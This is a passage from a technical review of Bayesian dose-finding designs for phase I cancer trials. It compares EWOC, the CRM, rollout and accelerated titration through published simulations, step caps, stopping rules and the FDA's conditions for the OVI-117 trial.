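The exponent r is closely related to EWOC's cost ratio. On a continuous range of doses, where p(d) is at least one half, the score is pʳ(1 − p). For r of 1 or more, this is highest at p = r/(1 + r), where the probability of an overdose is 1/(1 + r). This is EWOC's formula for α with r in place of K. With r = 3, the target overdose probability would be 0.25. Seno and colleagues recommend r = 1, which still gives a target of 0.50. Its effect comes from the gaps between fixed doses, where it favours the lower dose when the choice is close. A separate limit excludes only doses with an overdose probability above 0.90, although another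 rule returns the trial to the lowest dose if even that dose is more likely than not to be too toxic.

This mild asymmetry still had a clear effect in simulations with five doses and 36 patients. Raising r from 0 to 1 reduced the share of patients above the MTD by more than five percentage points in most of the 20 scenarios. In one scenario where the third dose was the MTD, the share fell from 27% to 18%, compared with 34% under the CRM, while the chance of selecting the right dose rose from 61% to 68%. But when the MTD was high, fewer patients received it. In a scenario where only the fifth dose reached the target, 42% of patients received that dose with r = 1, compared with 48% with r = 0 and 52% under the CRM. Seno and colleagues did not include EWOC in the comparison.

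### When a large overdose is far worse than a small one

EWOC's loss function adds the same penalty for every milligram above the MTD. This fits poorly with a drug that causes a few extra DLTs slightly above the MTD but kills patients at twice the MTD. The constant penalty also means that the EWOC dose does not depend on how far below it the MTD might lie.

In the example with five possible MTDs, suppose the lowest is 20 mg instead of 100 mg, still with a probability of 0.1. A dose of 200 mg could then be ten times the MTD instead of twice. EWOC still gives 200 mg, because the probability that the MTD is below 200 mg has not changed.

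With a loss that grows with the square of the overdose, unlike EWOC's, the best dose depends on how far below it the MTD could be. Suppose the loss from an overdose is 0.75(x − γ)²/100, which equals EWOC's when the overdose is exactly 100 mg, and the loss from an underdose is unchanged. If any dose is available, the best choice is 206 mg when the lowest possible MTD is 100 mg, but 170 mg when it is 20 mg. Lowering α would also reduce the dose, but it would do so whether or not a very low MTD was possible.

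Distance in milligrams is also an imperfect measure of harm, because the same overdose raises the risk of a DLT more on a steep curve than on a flat one. In Wheeler's simulated 5-FU trial, where the MTD is 300 mg/m², a dose 36 mg/m² above it causes DLTs in 43% of patients. Bartroff and Lai simulated a flatter curve, with an MTD of 227 mg/m² and DLTs in 30% of patients at the lowest dose. On that curve, a dose 36 mg/m² above the MTD causes DLTs in 35% of patients. The CRM gave 94% of patients an overdose in that setting, but 37% had a DLT, three percentage points above the target.

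Bartroff and Lai therefore tried a loss that measures errors by the probability of a DLT. If p(x) is the true probability at dose x, the loss is α(θ − p(x)) for an underdose and (1 − α)(p(x) − θ) for an overdose. They called the resulting design inverted overdose control. On the flat curve, its total toxicity-scale loss was about a third of that of a version of EWOC that raised α during the trial. But when they drew the true curves from the prior distribution, the new design did worse than EWOC even on its own loss, with a total of 1.44 against 1.03 over 24 patients. They suggested this may be because the DLT probability is very uncertain near the target early in a trial, which leads the design to start with low doses.

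This result may arise because the design minimises the toxicity-scale loss for each patient using only the information available at the time. Its low early doses may provide less information for choosing later ones, so minimising the loss for each patient does not necessarily give a better trial.

Both versions of the loss also measure the harm of an underdose poorly. Bartroff and Lai note that the ideal measure would be the response rate at the MTD minus the response rate at the dose given. That requires data on whether the drug works, which a phase I trial usually does not have in time.

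### From one patient to the whole trial

Besides affecting the patient who takes it, a dose produces information for treating later patients and for the final estimate of the MTD. In their 2010 paper, Bartroff and Lai combine these effects in a total risk:

total risk = E[loss(x₁, γ) + loss(x₂, γ) + … + loss(xₙ, γ) + (γ̂ − γ)²]

Here n is the number of patients, γ̂ is the final estimate of the MTD, and the loss is the one EWOC uses. EWOC minimises each patient's loss as that patient arrives. To minimise the whole sum, the investigators would have to work backwards, finding the best last dose for every possible history of the trial, then the best second-to-last dose given those choices, and so on. This calculation is intractable because there are too many possible posterior distributions.

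Rollout, the method behind Bartroff and Lai's look-ahead design, approximates the best possible design by assuming a simple rule for all later patients. To evaluate a candidate dose, a computer draws a possible true curve from the posterior distribution, simulates the patient's result, and runs the rest of the trial with EWOC choosing the doses. It repeats this many times and averages the total loss. The real patient receives the candidate with the lowest average, and the process repeats for the next patient. With exact averages, rollout cannot have a higher total risk than the rule it starts from, because that rule's own dose is always one of the candidates. Bartroff and Lai cite a 1991 proof by Bayard that applying rollout again to each improved rule never makes the design worse, and that n repetitions give the best possible design.

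To compare the designs in the 5-FU setting, they simulated 2,000 trials of each design, with 24 patients per trial and true curves drawn from the prior distribution. The table gives the estimation error as a fraction of the dose range.

| Design | Total risk | Typical error of the final MTD estimate | Patients with a DLT | Patients given an overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of EWOC | 0.81 | 0.126 | 27.7% | 29.2% |
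| Hybrid of EWOC and a learning design | 0.92 | 0.128 | 24.7% | 23.5% |
| EWOC | 1.13 | 0.138 | 26.2% | 19.7% |
| CRM | 1.65 | 0.118 | 36.4% | 62.7% |
| Learning design | 1.71 | 0.126 | 23.4% | 12.4% |
| Learning design with a 5% overdose limit | 1.96 | 0.143 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 3+3 with 10 dose levels | 1.87 | 0.138 | 17.1% | 0.9% |
| 3+3 with 20 dose levels | 2.19 | 0.161 | 14.1% | 0.8% |

Rollout gave more patients an overdose than EWOC did, but the share with a DLT was only 1.5 percentage points higher. Bartroff and Lai infer from the risks that the overdoses under EWOC were larger. Nearly all of rollout's improvement in total risk came from better doses during the trial. The squared error of EWOC's final estimate is about 0.02, out of a total risk of 1.13, so even a perfect estimate would have reduced the risk very little. The contribution is small because the total risk includes this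 error only once, however many future patients will take a dose based on the estimate.

The designs built for learning choose the doses that reveal most about the curve. They had high total risks because they underdosed many patients. One of them estimated the MTD less accurately than EWOC because its strict overdose limit kept it from using the informative doses. The CRM, which targets the MTD itself, had the smallest estimation error of all the designs, but it overdosed most of its patients.

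The ranking of the designs depends on the loss. Every risk in the table uses EWOC's asymmetric loss. When Bartroff and Lai scored the designs with squared error instead, the CRM did better than EWOC, and a rollout based on the CRM did better than both.

Rollout's computing time made it awkward to use, so they also built a hybrid that approximates it:

dose = (1 − ε) × EWOC dose + ε × learning dose

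The weight ε depends on how uncertain the MTD still is, measured as the posterior standard deviation divided by the prior's. Bartroff and Lai estimated this relationship from simulated rollouts. In a study with 10 patients, they repeated the process using the first hybrid as the starting rule. The second hybrid gave the learning dose a weight of 22% before uncertainty had fallen, and no weight once the standard deviation had dropped by about a quarter. Its total risk was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for rollout and 0.84 for EWOC. It overdosed 28% of patients, compared with 31% for rollout and 22% for EWOC. A clinic could use such a design with a printed table of weights.

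All of these calculations depend on the prior distribution. To test a prior that was too optimistic, Bartroff and Lai set the true MTD near the bottom of the range, at about 183 mg/m². Under EWOC, 46% of patients then received overdoses, compared with 39% under rollout and 65% under the CRM. The share fell to 33% when rollout followed a cautious first stage of two groups of three patients. In each group, two patients received a dose from a fixed series, as in the 3+3 design, and the third received the EWOC dose.

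### Present patients and later ones

EWOC gives each patient the dose that minimises their own expected loss. Rollout looks ahead, so it may give a patient a dose that is worse for them because its result will help others. Bartroff and Lai call concern for the current patient individual ethics and concern for the others collective ethics. The total risk weights all patients in the trial equally, so minimising it means a larger loss for one patient whenever this reduces the others' combined loss by more. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher had designed the CRM to avoid such sacrifices.

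The design in their 2011 paper, Bartroff and Lai explain, makes the exchange explicit by looking ahead only one patient. It chooses the dose x that minimises

expected loss of this patient + λ × expected loss of the next patient

where the next patient receives the EWOC dose after the investigators learn this patient's result. The weight λ can exceed 1, because this one patient stands in for everyone who follows. A λ of zero gives EWOC back.

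With λ = 4 in the 5-FU setting, 27% of patients in the look-ahead design received an overdose and 29% had a DLT, compared with 37% and 34% in the version of EWOC that raises α during the trial. The look-ahead design also had a slightly lower total loss and a slightly more accurate final estimate. Taking later patients into account therefore left most patients no worse off than they would have been under that version of EWOC.

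However, about 14% of the design's moves were incoherent, meaning that the dose went up after a DLT or down after a patient without one. EWOC made no such moves in this setting. Bartroff and Lai point out that investigators can enforce coherence by considering only doses no higher than the last one if that patient had a DLT, and no lower if not. But that restriction removes some of the informative doses that the look-ahead calculation favours.

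### Planning under a step cap

Planning matters more when dosing mistakes cannot be corrected later in the trial. Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, simulated trials in which the dose could rise by at most 3.5 units at a time and could never fall. After each group of three patients, the next group received the EWOC dose if it lay within these limits, and otherwise the nearest dose that did. If the EWOC dose was below the current one, the dose stayed the same, even if this broke the overdose bound.

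Lee used a continuous toxicity score rather than a yes-or-no record of DLT, and counted a DLT when the score reached a threshold. The target θ was 0.10 and α was 0.05, so an overdose was penalized 19 times as heavily as an underdose of the same size. Three of the five models assumed a simple relationship between dose and average score. Two of these used a straight line, one with a known spread of scores and one with an unknown spread, and the third used a power curve. The other two models added up 200 small regression trees, each of which divides the dose range into intervals and assigns a value to each interval, so the curve can take almost any shape. To make toxicity rise with dose, one version adjusted the fitted curve afterwards and the other constrained every tree.

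Each trial had 45 patients, a starting dose of 6 and a true MTD of 50. Lee ran 100 trials for each model on seven true curves and took the last dose given as the estimate of the MTD. The table shows the average distance between this estimate and the true MTD, as a percentage of the true MTD.

| True curve | Line, known spread | Line, unknown spread | Power curve | Trees, adjusted afterwards | Trees, constrained |
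|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.83 | 3.98 | 3.24 |
| Piecewise linear | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 3.02 | 3.00 |
| Quadratic | 10.00 | 3.02 | 0.55 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Square root | 20.05 | 35.56 | 6.90 | 9.49 | 8.73 |
| Sigmoid | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.43 |
| Exponential | 10.00 | 3.18 | 2.23 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| Logarithmic | 16.49 | 25.26 | 9.44 | 8.93 | 7.90 |

One of the tree models had the smallest error on four of the seven curves. The tree models were also safer on some curves. On the exponential curve, those with later adjustment averaged 0.7 DLTs per trial, compared with 4.0 for the power model and more than 5 for the straight-line models. The tree models did worse where a simple model had the right shape, as on the linear curve, because they had to estimate the shape from the data.

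The step cap explains the repeated value of 10.00. Fifteen groups of patients allow 14 increases, so no trial could go above 6 + 14 × 3.5 = 55, which is 10% above the MTD. The models with this error reached that dose in every trial. Without the cap they might have gone much further, so the table understates how far a wrong model can overshoot. The cap can also cause an underdose. With 30 patients, the highest reachable dose was 37.5, which is 25% below the MTD, and both tree models ended there in every trial.

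Because the dose cannot fall, delaying an increase has a drawback that EWOC's loss leaves out. Suppose a trial has treated 33 patients and is at a dose of 36. Four groups remain, so it can still reach 50. If the next group stays at 36, the highest reachable dose drops to 46.5, and a trial with an MTD of 50 must then end at least 7% too low. However, if an increase turns out to be too large, the trial cannot reverse it.

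Lee's rollout takes both risks into account. It simulates the rest of the trial for each candidate dose, with the cap, the ban on reductions and the stopping rule in force. In place of EWOC's loss, it minimises a weighted sum of the number of DLTs, the number of patients given overdoses and the relative error of the last dose. Lee proves that the expected value of this sum is never higher under rollout than under EWOC, provided that:

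- the weights are fixed in advance and none is negative;
- the candidates form a finite set that always includes the EWOC dose;
- both rules use the same model, dose limits and stopping rule;
- the computer calculates the averages over future results exactly.

The last condition fails in practice because a computer can simulate only a limited number of trials. If its estimate for every candidate is within ε of the true value, rollout can do worse than EWOC by up to 2ε for each remaining group of patients. Lee does not establish such a limit for the software. The guarantee also holds only on average under the model and its prior distribution, so it does not apply if the true curve has a different shape.

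Lee tested rollout only in a favourable case, using the straight-line model with known spread on a true curve that was also a straight line. Rollout had a lower average loss than EWOC with step caps of 3.5, 7 and 10.5 units, for all three sets of weights. The straight-line model has a simple formula for updating the posterior distribution. The other four models must be refitted numerically for every simulated group of patients, which makes rollout much slower for the tree models that did best on irregular curves.

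## What the bound guarantees and why fixed limits are added

EWOC limits the probability that the next dose x is above the MTD:

P(γ < x | data) ≤ α

If the prior and the assumed curve are right, then on average over many trials, at most a share α of patients will receive an overdose. But the bound covers one patient at a time, treats small and large overdoses alike, and does not directly limit DLTs. Many trials therefore add fixed limits that apply regardless of the model's output.

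### The next patient's risk of a DLT

With α = 0.25, the next patient's chance of a DLT can be well above 25%. If the dose is above the MTD, a DLT could be almost certain. If it is at or below the MTD, the chance of a DLT is at most θ, because toxicity rises with dose. Weighting these two cases by their probabilities gives a ceiling:

P(DLT at x | data) ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × θ = α + (1 − α)θ

For α = 0.25 and θ = 1/3, the ceiling is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50. Lowering α to 0.10 reduces it to 0.40, but no α can bring it below θ, the DLT rate the investigators have accepted.

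The predicted risk is usually lower than this. In the 5-FU trial, the second patient's dose of 211 mg/m² has a 25% probability of being an overdose. Averaged over the curves the prior allows, the chance of a DLT is about 63% if the dose is an overdose and about 22% if it is not. The overall chance of a DLT is therefore 0.25 × 0.63 + 0.75 × 0.22, or about 32%. These figures do not directly limit the risk of death, because a reversible drop in blood counts and a fatal reaction each count as one DLT.

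### The size of an overdose

The bound does not depend on how far the MTD might lie below the dose, so it can permit a very large overdose. In the R115777 trial, with a range of 60 to 600 mg/m², the formula gives a second dose of 222 mg/m², and this dose has a 30% probability of being an overdose. That includes a 9% probability that the MTD is below 111 mg/m², in which case the patient would receive more than twice the MTD.

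Investigators could add a second bound for large overdoses. Suppose they accept at most a 1% probability that the dose is more than twice the MTD. Half the dose could then be at most 60 + 0.01 × 540 = 65.4 mg/m², so the second patient would receive at most 131 mg/m². This bound would still rely on the prior, which at that stage reflects little more than the investigators' choice of range.

### The risk over a whole trial

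If each of n patients has at most an α probability of receiving an overdose, the expected number of overdoses is at most nα. In a 30-patient trial with α = 0.25 and a safe first dose, the bound is 29 × 0.25, or about seven overdoses.

The probability of at least one overdose is also at most nα, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. It can reach nα if no two patients can both be overdosed, for example when at most one patient is unusually sensitive and nobody knows which. If all patients share one MTD, the bound is slightly lower, at 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. The table compares the two bounds.

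| Bound per step (α) | Steps (n) | Expected overdoses, at most | Chance of at least one, at most (nα) | The same with one shared MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 100% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.05 | 5% | 4.9% |

The actual chance is often lower, because overdoses tend to come in runs, as they did in Wheeler's simulated trial.

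Investigators in cancer trials expect some overdoses. In a trial where even one would be unacceptable, investigators can limit the total risk of an overdose across all the steps and divide that limit among them. A total of 5% over ten steps allows 0.5% per step, as in the last row of the table. The shares can also be unequal, such as 2% for the first step and 0.33% for each of the other nine. Either way, the escalation becomes very slow. With α = 0.005, the second dose in the 5-FU trial would be 141.4 mg/m², only 1% above the first, and under the corresponding loss function an overdose would be 199 times as bad as an underdose of the same size.

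### Dependence on the prior

Tighiouart and Rogatko acknowledge that the bound is only as reliable as the posterior distribution behind it. In their example, the prior is flat and the true MTD is close to the starting dose. The prior then puts most of its weight on MTDs that are too high, and the posterior needs data from many patients to concentrate around the true value. For the same reason, EWOC overdosed 46% of patients in Bartroff and Lai's test of an optimistic prior, although the calculated probability of overdose met the bound for each of them.

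An overly pessimistic prior can stop a trial from reaching the right dose. Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, simulated CRM trials with six dose levels, 32 patients treated in pairs and a target rate of 0.30. They ran the same CRM with three priors, which gave the highest dose a 15%, 5% or 0.2% probability of being the MTD. When that dose was the MTD, the trials identified it 41%, 29% and 7% of the time, respectively. The most pessimistic prior did best when the MTD was the second-lowest dose, finding it in 54% of trials, compared with 46% and 47% for the others. The choice of prior affected the results at least as much as the choice between the CRM and two quite different designs.

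### A missing predictor in the ABR-217620 trial

The model can also omit something that affects toxicity. This happened in a trial of ABR-217620 (naptumomab estafenatox), which joins a tumour-seeking antibody fragment to a modified bacterial toxin that activates immune cells. Some people already have antibodies against such toxins, and these antibodies had weakened an earlier version of the drug. Tighiouart and Rogatko therefore used a form of EWOC that adjusted each patient's dose to their antibody level, with a target rate θ of 0.20.

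The trial began with lung cancer patients, and the investigators later amended the protocol to admit patients with pancreatic or kidney cancer. The dosing model did not include cancer type. The DLT rate was very different in the two groups that Tighiouart and Rogatko compared, although the overall rate, 6 of 39 patients (15.4%), was below the 20% target.

| Type of cancer | Patients | Patients with a DLT | DLT rate |
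|---|---|---|---|
| Lung or pancreatic | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| Kidney | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| All | 39 | 6 | 15% |

Tighiouart and Rogatko conclude that the kidney cancer patients were overdosed and the others underdosed. In *Phase I dose escalation, pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic study of naptumomab estafenatox*, Borghaei, Alpaugh and colleagues (2009) report separate MTDs of 15 µg/kg for kidney cancer and 26 µg/kg for lung and pancreatic cancer. The DLTs were fever, low blood pressure, acute liver toxicity and vascular leak syndrome, in which fluid escapes from small blood vessels.

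With only six DLTs, the evidence for a difference between the cancers is suggestive but not conclusive. When Tighiouart and Rogatko added cancer type to the model, the 95% interval for its effect on the log-odds of a DLT ran from −4.6 to 0.6. Most of this interval corresponds to a lower risk in lung and pancreatic cancer, but it includes zero. A biological difference is plausible, since *Naptumomab Estafenatox* (Eisen, Hedlund and colleagues, 2014) reports that the drug raised levels of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, more in kidney cancer patients than in the others. Leaving cancer type out of the model may not explain all of the overdosing, because the investigators also raised α from 0.25 to 0.50 after the ninth patient, in steps of 0.05. Later patients therefore had weaker protection even under the model's own assumptions.

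Including a predictor that turns out not to matter does little harm. Tighiouart and Rogatko cite a study in which they and a colleague simulated trials with two groups of patients. When the groups had different MTDs, ignoring the difference led to more overdoses, while running a separate trial for each group made the estimates less precise. When the groups had the same MTD, a design that allowed for a difference led to only a few more overdoses, and only if the MTD was low.

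A predictor that seems unimportant in one population can also matter in another. The phase I investigators concluded that side effects did not depend on antibody levels, but most of their patients had low levels. Eisen and colleagues report that in a later trial of 513 people with kidney cancer, which recruited in different countries, antibody levels were high enough in some regions to suggest that patients there had too little exposure to the drug.

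### How much one trial can differ from the average

Even with a good prior and model, α describes an average over many possible trials, while investigators run only one. Oron and Hoff studied how widely single trials vary around such averages. They tested the CRM in most detail and did not test EWOC. They place both in one family because both estimate the MTD from all the results so far and use that estimate to choose each dose.

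They ran 1,000 simulated trials for each of six true curves, with 16 pairs of patients per trial. On a curve where the third dose was the MTD, the CRM gave that dose to an average of about 8.5 of the 15 pairs after the first. The most common number was 11, but in 14% of the trials two or fewer pairs received that dose. On another curve, the second dose was both the MTD and the starting dose. In about a fifth of those trials, the CRM left that dose immediately and never returned.

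The order in which patients enter explains much of this variation. Oron and Hoff repeated the simulations using a fixed set of 32 patients for each curve, with a set toxicity threshold for each patient, and changed only the patients' order. The results varied almost as much as before. Because the CRM gives each pair the dose that currently looks best, a few early results can hold the trial at one dose, and later results shift the estimate less and less. By the eighth pair, about half of the trials had given the same dose five times in a row. Trials that settled early were no more likely to settle on the MTD.

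Oron and Hoff also compared the CRM with an up-and-down design, which uses only the latest results. It moves up one level after two consecutive patients at a dose have no DLT, and down one level after every DLT. They simulated 2,000 trials of each design, with randomly generated curves, seven dose levels and 25 patients per trial.

| Outcome | CRM | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|
| Trial identified the MTD | 53.0% | 51.3% |
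| At least half of patients received the MTD | 43.3% | 11.9% |
| Fewer patients received the MTD than if the doses had been shared out equally | 29.4% | 13.7% |
| More than nine patients had a DLT | 5.1% | 2.7% |

(The last three rows leave out the first patient, whose dose is fixed.)

The CRM gave more trials with many patients at the right dose, but also more trials with very few. Oron and Hoff prefer up-and-down designs, which they helped develop, but the spread they found matters for any rule of this kind. EWOC is more cautious than the CRM, but an early run of good or bad luck can still take a single trial far from the average.

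They also describe a 2004 trial by Mathew and colleagues of docetaxel combined with imatinib in men with prostate cancer. It used a CRM with six dose levels, from 20 to 45 mg/m² a week, and no rule against skipping levels. None of the first six patients, at 30 mg/m², had a DLT, and the dose was then raised straight to 45. Three of the four patients at 45 had a DLT, as did five of the next six at 35 and three of the six treated after a return to 30. In all, 11 of the 22 patients had a DLT, against a target rate of 30%.

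### Step caps and stopping rules

A step cap limits how far one dose may exceed the last, whatever the model recommends. If the cap is a doubling, the next patient receives

the lower of the EWOC dose and 2 × the last dose

Such a cap can only reduce the dose, so the overdose bound still holds. It also limits the size of an overdose without relying on the prior. If the last dose was at or below the MTD, the next cannot be more than twice the MTD. In the R115777 trial, the formula gave a second dose of 222 mg/m², which a doubling cap would have reduced to 120 mg/m². In the 5-FU trial, the cap would have changed nothing, because the second dose was only 51% above the first.

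A cap on decreases, by contrast, can break the bound, as the ban on reductions in Lee's simulations could.

The form of a cap also matters. In the prostate cancer trial, the dose rose 50%, from 30 to 45 mg/m², which a doubling cap would have allowed. Under a rule against skipping levels, the second group would have received 35 mg/m² instead. That dose also turned out to be too toxic, but the investigators would have learned this before anyone received 45 mg/m².

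A cap limits each dose increase but not the total increase over several steps. If a patient happens to tolerate an overdose, the next dose can be twice as high. Trials therefore often combine caps with rules about observed toxicity. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes such a design for a trial of two cancer drugs, M1774 and niraparib. The design allows escalation only to a regimen whose DLT rate, according to the model, is unlikely to exceed 35%. Each escalation may also change only one element, such as the dose of one drug or the schedule, and may not more than double the dose of M1774. If any patient in the current group has a DLT, neither drug's dose may rise.

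A stopping rule ends the trial when no available dose seems acceptable. In the design from *Local continual reassessment methods for dose finding and optimization in drug-combination trials*, investigators drop a combination of doses, and all higher ones, if the probability that it is too toxic exceeds a cutoff, often 0.95. If they drop even the lowest combination, they end the trial without recommending a dose. At 0.95, the rule removes only doses that are almost certainly too toxic, so it cannot replace a bound such as α = 0.25.

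The original EWOC needs a stopping rule from outside the model. Its prior assumes that the MTD is at or above the lowest dose, so the calculated probability that the lowest dose is an overdose stays at zero however many patients have DLTs there. Tighiouart and Rogatko advise stopping if the first patient has a DLT, which solves part of the problem. Investigators can address the rest by setting a maximum number of DLTs at the lowest dose, or by using a prior that allows an MTD below the lowest dose.

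### The FDA's conditions for the OVI-117 trial

In June 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed an EWOC protocol for the first trial of OVI-117, a drug for advanced solid tumours. The trial was to treat 30 patients at doses between 130 and 3,500 mg/m², with a target rate of 0.33. Rogatko and colleagues quote the changes that the FDA requested:

- The protocol must state the amount of drug at each dose level.
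- The trial may treat one patient per level only until the first grade 2 side effect that is at least possibly related to the drug. From then on, including at that level, it must treat at least three.
- The dose may never rise by more than 100%, or by more than 50% after the first grade 2 toxicity.
- If at least 33% of the patients at a level have DLTs, the dose must not rise "even if the model recommends it".

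According to Rogatko and colleagues, the FDA rejected EWOC and imposed accelerated titration, a variant of the 3+3 design. But the FDA's last condition refers to a model's recommendations, so at least part of its request would fit a model-based trial with fixed limits. Rogatko and colleagues objected that the FDA had approved earlier EWOC trials with continuous doses and one patient per dose, and they cited two examples, including the ABR-217620 trial. They called the decision a "missed opportunity" in a 2013 conference paper.

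The quoted requests do not explain the FDA's reasons, but the size of the possible steps would justify concern. Suppose the protocol used the flat prior from Rogatko and colleagues' later simulations. If the first patient had no DLT at 130 mg/m², the second would receive

130 + 0.25 × (3,500 − 130) = 972.5 mg/m²

The second dose is about 7.5 times the first, based on evidence from a single patient. Under the flat prior, it has an 11% probability of being more than twice the MTD. The FDA's cap would have limited it to 260 mg/m².

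The other conditions also address weaknesses. Standard EWOC records a grade 2 side effect as "no DLT", which leads it to raise the dose, although a doctor might see the side effect as an early warning. Treating three patients at a level makes a toxic dose less likely to look safe by chance. If a dose causes DLTs in 60% of patients, the chance of seeing none is 40% with one patient but 6.4% with three. The 33% rule works even if the assumed curve is wrong, because it depends only on observed DLTs. However, both rules need several patients at the same dose, which is hard to combine with a method that calculates a new dose for each patient.

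Similar limits appear in other trials. In *A phase 1 study of PARP-inhibitor ABT-767 in advanced solid tumors*, investigators doubled the dose until the first grade 2 toxicity, then raised it by 25% to 75% at a time.

The limits also have a disadvantage for patients. Suppose the MTD of OVI-117 was near 3,500 mg/m² and the first grade 2 side effect occurred at 260 mg/m². The trial would then need seven more increases to reach the top dose, with three patients at each level on the way. Even with no DLTs, 22 of the 30 patients would receive lower doses first, many of them far below the MTD.

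### EWOC against accelerated titration

After the rejection, Rogatko and colleagues compared EWOC with accelerated titration in simulations. Rogatko helped to invent EWOC and his colleague Tighiouart has developed it further, so they are not neutral judges. The accelerated design treats one patient per dose until the first side effect of grade 2 or worse, then continues in groups of three under 3+3 rules with smaller increases. They tested six versions of this design, combining two starting doses with three sets of increases, including the FDA's 100% and 50%. They also tested two versions of EWOC, both with α = 0.25 and 30 patients. One used only DLTs, and the other also used grade 2 side effects.

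Doses ran from 0 to 1, and the true MTD was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.7. Each MTD was paired with three rates of grade 2 or worse side effects at the lowest dose, giving nine scenarios, and each design was simulated in 1,000 trials per scenario. Rogatko and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other dose-toxicity curves, none of which matched the one EWOC assumed.

Both versions of EWOC gave a larger share of patients a dose within 15% of the MTD in every scenario. They also estimated the MTD more accurately when it was 0.5 or 0.7, but the designs were similarly accurate when it was 0.1. On the curve assumed in EWOC, its average DLT rate was never above 34%, against a target of 33%. Accelerated titration averaged 23%, but the rate was nearly 50% in the versions that started at 0.1 when the MTD was also 0.1. On the flatter curves, EWOC exceeded its safety threshold in some scenarios.

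This is good evidence that EWOC treats more patients close to the MTD, but weaker evidence that it is as safe as accelerated titration. Accelerated titration does not let the user set θ and tends to stop at doses with a lower DLT rate, so a target of 33% favours EWOC. The accelerated versions with the highest DLT rates started at the MTD, while EWOC always started at 0. The accelerated trials also ranged from about five patients to more than 50.

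The scale may also have slowed the accelerated design. If 0 stood for OVI-117's lowest dose and 1 for its highest, doubling the scaled dose from 0.01 to 0.02 would raise the actual dose from 164 to 197 mg/m², an increase of 20%, whereas the FDA's rule would allow 100%.

Averages over 30 patients also barely reflect the early jump in dose that a step cap would prevent, because one patient has little effect on a trial's overall DLT rate. Each simulated trial assumed that the first patient had no DLT, so EWOC always gave the second patient a dose of 0.25. When the true MTD was 0.1, this was a large overdose. Rogatko and colleagues give the DLT risk at the lowest dose for two of their curves, 12.6% and 2%. On these curves, the second patient's chance of a DLT works out at 76% and 98%.

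Rogatko and colleagues did not test EWOC with the FDA's limits added. Their results favour EWOC over accelerated titration on accuracy but do not show how much of that advantage would remain under a doubling cap.

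## Relaxing the bound as patients are treated

With α fixed at 0.25, EWOC gives every patient after the first a dose below the median of the MTD's posterior distribution. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, this dose, the 0.25-quantile, is about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the median, or about 40 mg/m² if the standard deviation is 60 mg/m². The margin protects patients treated early, when investigators know little about the drug, but it also keeps later patients at doses that are probably too low. Many investigators therefore start with a low α and raise it in steps to 0.50, at which point each patient receives the median.

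### Why investigators raise α

Tighiouart and Rogatko justify relaxing the bound by how large an overdose could be at each stage of the trial. At the start, the MTD could be almost anywhere in the range, so a dose might be several times too high. As results accumulate, the posterior distribution of the MTD narrows and a very large overdose becomes unlikely, even if a small one remains quite possible.

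EWOC's own loss function does not support this argument, because it gives no reason for the relative weights of overdosing and underdosing to change between the fifth patient and the thirty-fifth. The argument has support under an alternative that keeps EWOC's loss for an underdose but assigns a loss of 0.75(x − γ)²/100 to an overdose. For a bell-shaped posterior distribution, the best dose then has a 22% probability of being an overdose if the standard deviation is 100 mg, 34% if it is 50 mg and 47% if it is 25 mg. α should therefore rise as the estimate becomes more precise, which is not quite the same as rising with the number of patients.

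The other reason to raise α is to bring the last patients' doses close to the dose the trial recommends at the end. If α is fixed at a low value, the next dose tends to be below the MTD, and the posterior median, the other candidate for the recommendation, may be much larger than any dose a patient in the trial has taken, a concern that Wheeler and colleagues credit to Berry and colleagues. Once α reaches 0.50, the next dose is the posterior median.

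The R115777 trial in Philadelphia used a rising α. R115777 blocks farnesyltransferase, an enzyme that certain proteins, including ras, need to function. Patients took the drug by mouth for 21 days, then rested for seven. With θ at 1/3, the investigators started α at 0.30, as a compromise between the drug's possible benefit and its side effects, and raised it in small increments to 0.50. After 33 patients the posterior median was 328 mg/m², so this was the dose for the 34th.

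The estimate was still very imprecise, with a 95% interval for the MTD of 160.5 to 536.1 mg/m², which covers 70% of the dose range of 60 to 600 mg/m². If the MTD were at the lower end of that interval, 328 mg/m² would be twice the MTD, and if it were at the upper end, 328 mg/m² would be 39% below the MTD. Had α stayed at 0.30, the next dose would have been roughly 280 mg/m², assuming a bell-shaped distribution. The argument that large overdoses become unlikely late in a trial was therefore weak here, although α had risen to 0.50.

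### Four schedules

In the formulas below, αₙ is the bound that sets patient n's dose, α_min is the starting value and N is the planned number of patients. Each schedule starts with the second patient.

Tighiouart and Rogatko kept α at 0.25 for patients 2 to 9 and then raised it by 0.05 per patient:

αₙ = min(0.50, αₙ₋₁ + 0.05) for n ≥ 10

The bound α reaches 0.50 at patient 14. Many of the trials they designed in Philadelphia and Atlanta used some form of rising α, but they acknowledge that nobody had studied how such designs performed.

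Chu, Lin and Shih did so in *Unifying CRM and EWOC designs for phase I cancer clinical trials* (2009). Their hybrid design starts as EWOC and ends by giving each patient the median. It raises α in equal steps over the first half of the trial:

αₙ = min(0.50, α_min + (0.50 − α_min) × (n − 2)/(N/2 − 1))

With 40 patients and α_min = 0.25, each step is about 0.013 and α reaches 0.50 at patient 21. In simulations, the hybrid generally converged on the MTD faster than EWOC with a fixed α, and it overdosed fewer patients than the CRM did. Both advantages were clearest when the MTD was in the upper half of the dose range.

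Another schedule, escalation in the absence of toxicity, makes each increase depend on the last result:

αₙ₊₁ = min(0.50, αₙ + 0.05) if patient n had no DLT

αₙ₊₁ = αₙ if patient n had a DLT

Diniz and colleagues trace this condition to a 2013 proposal by Rogatko and Tighiouart.

The toxicity-dependent bound of Wheeler and colleagues applies the same condition but ties the speed of the increase to the length of the trial:

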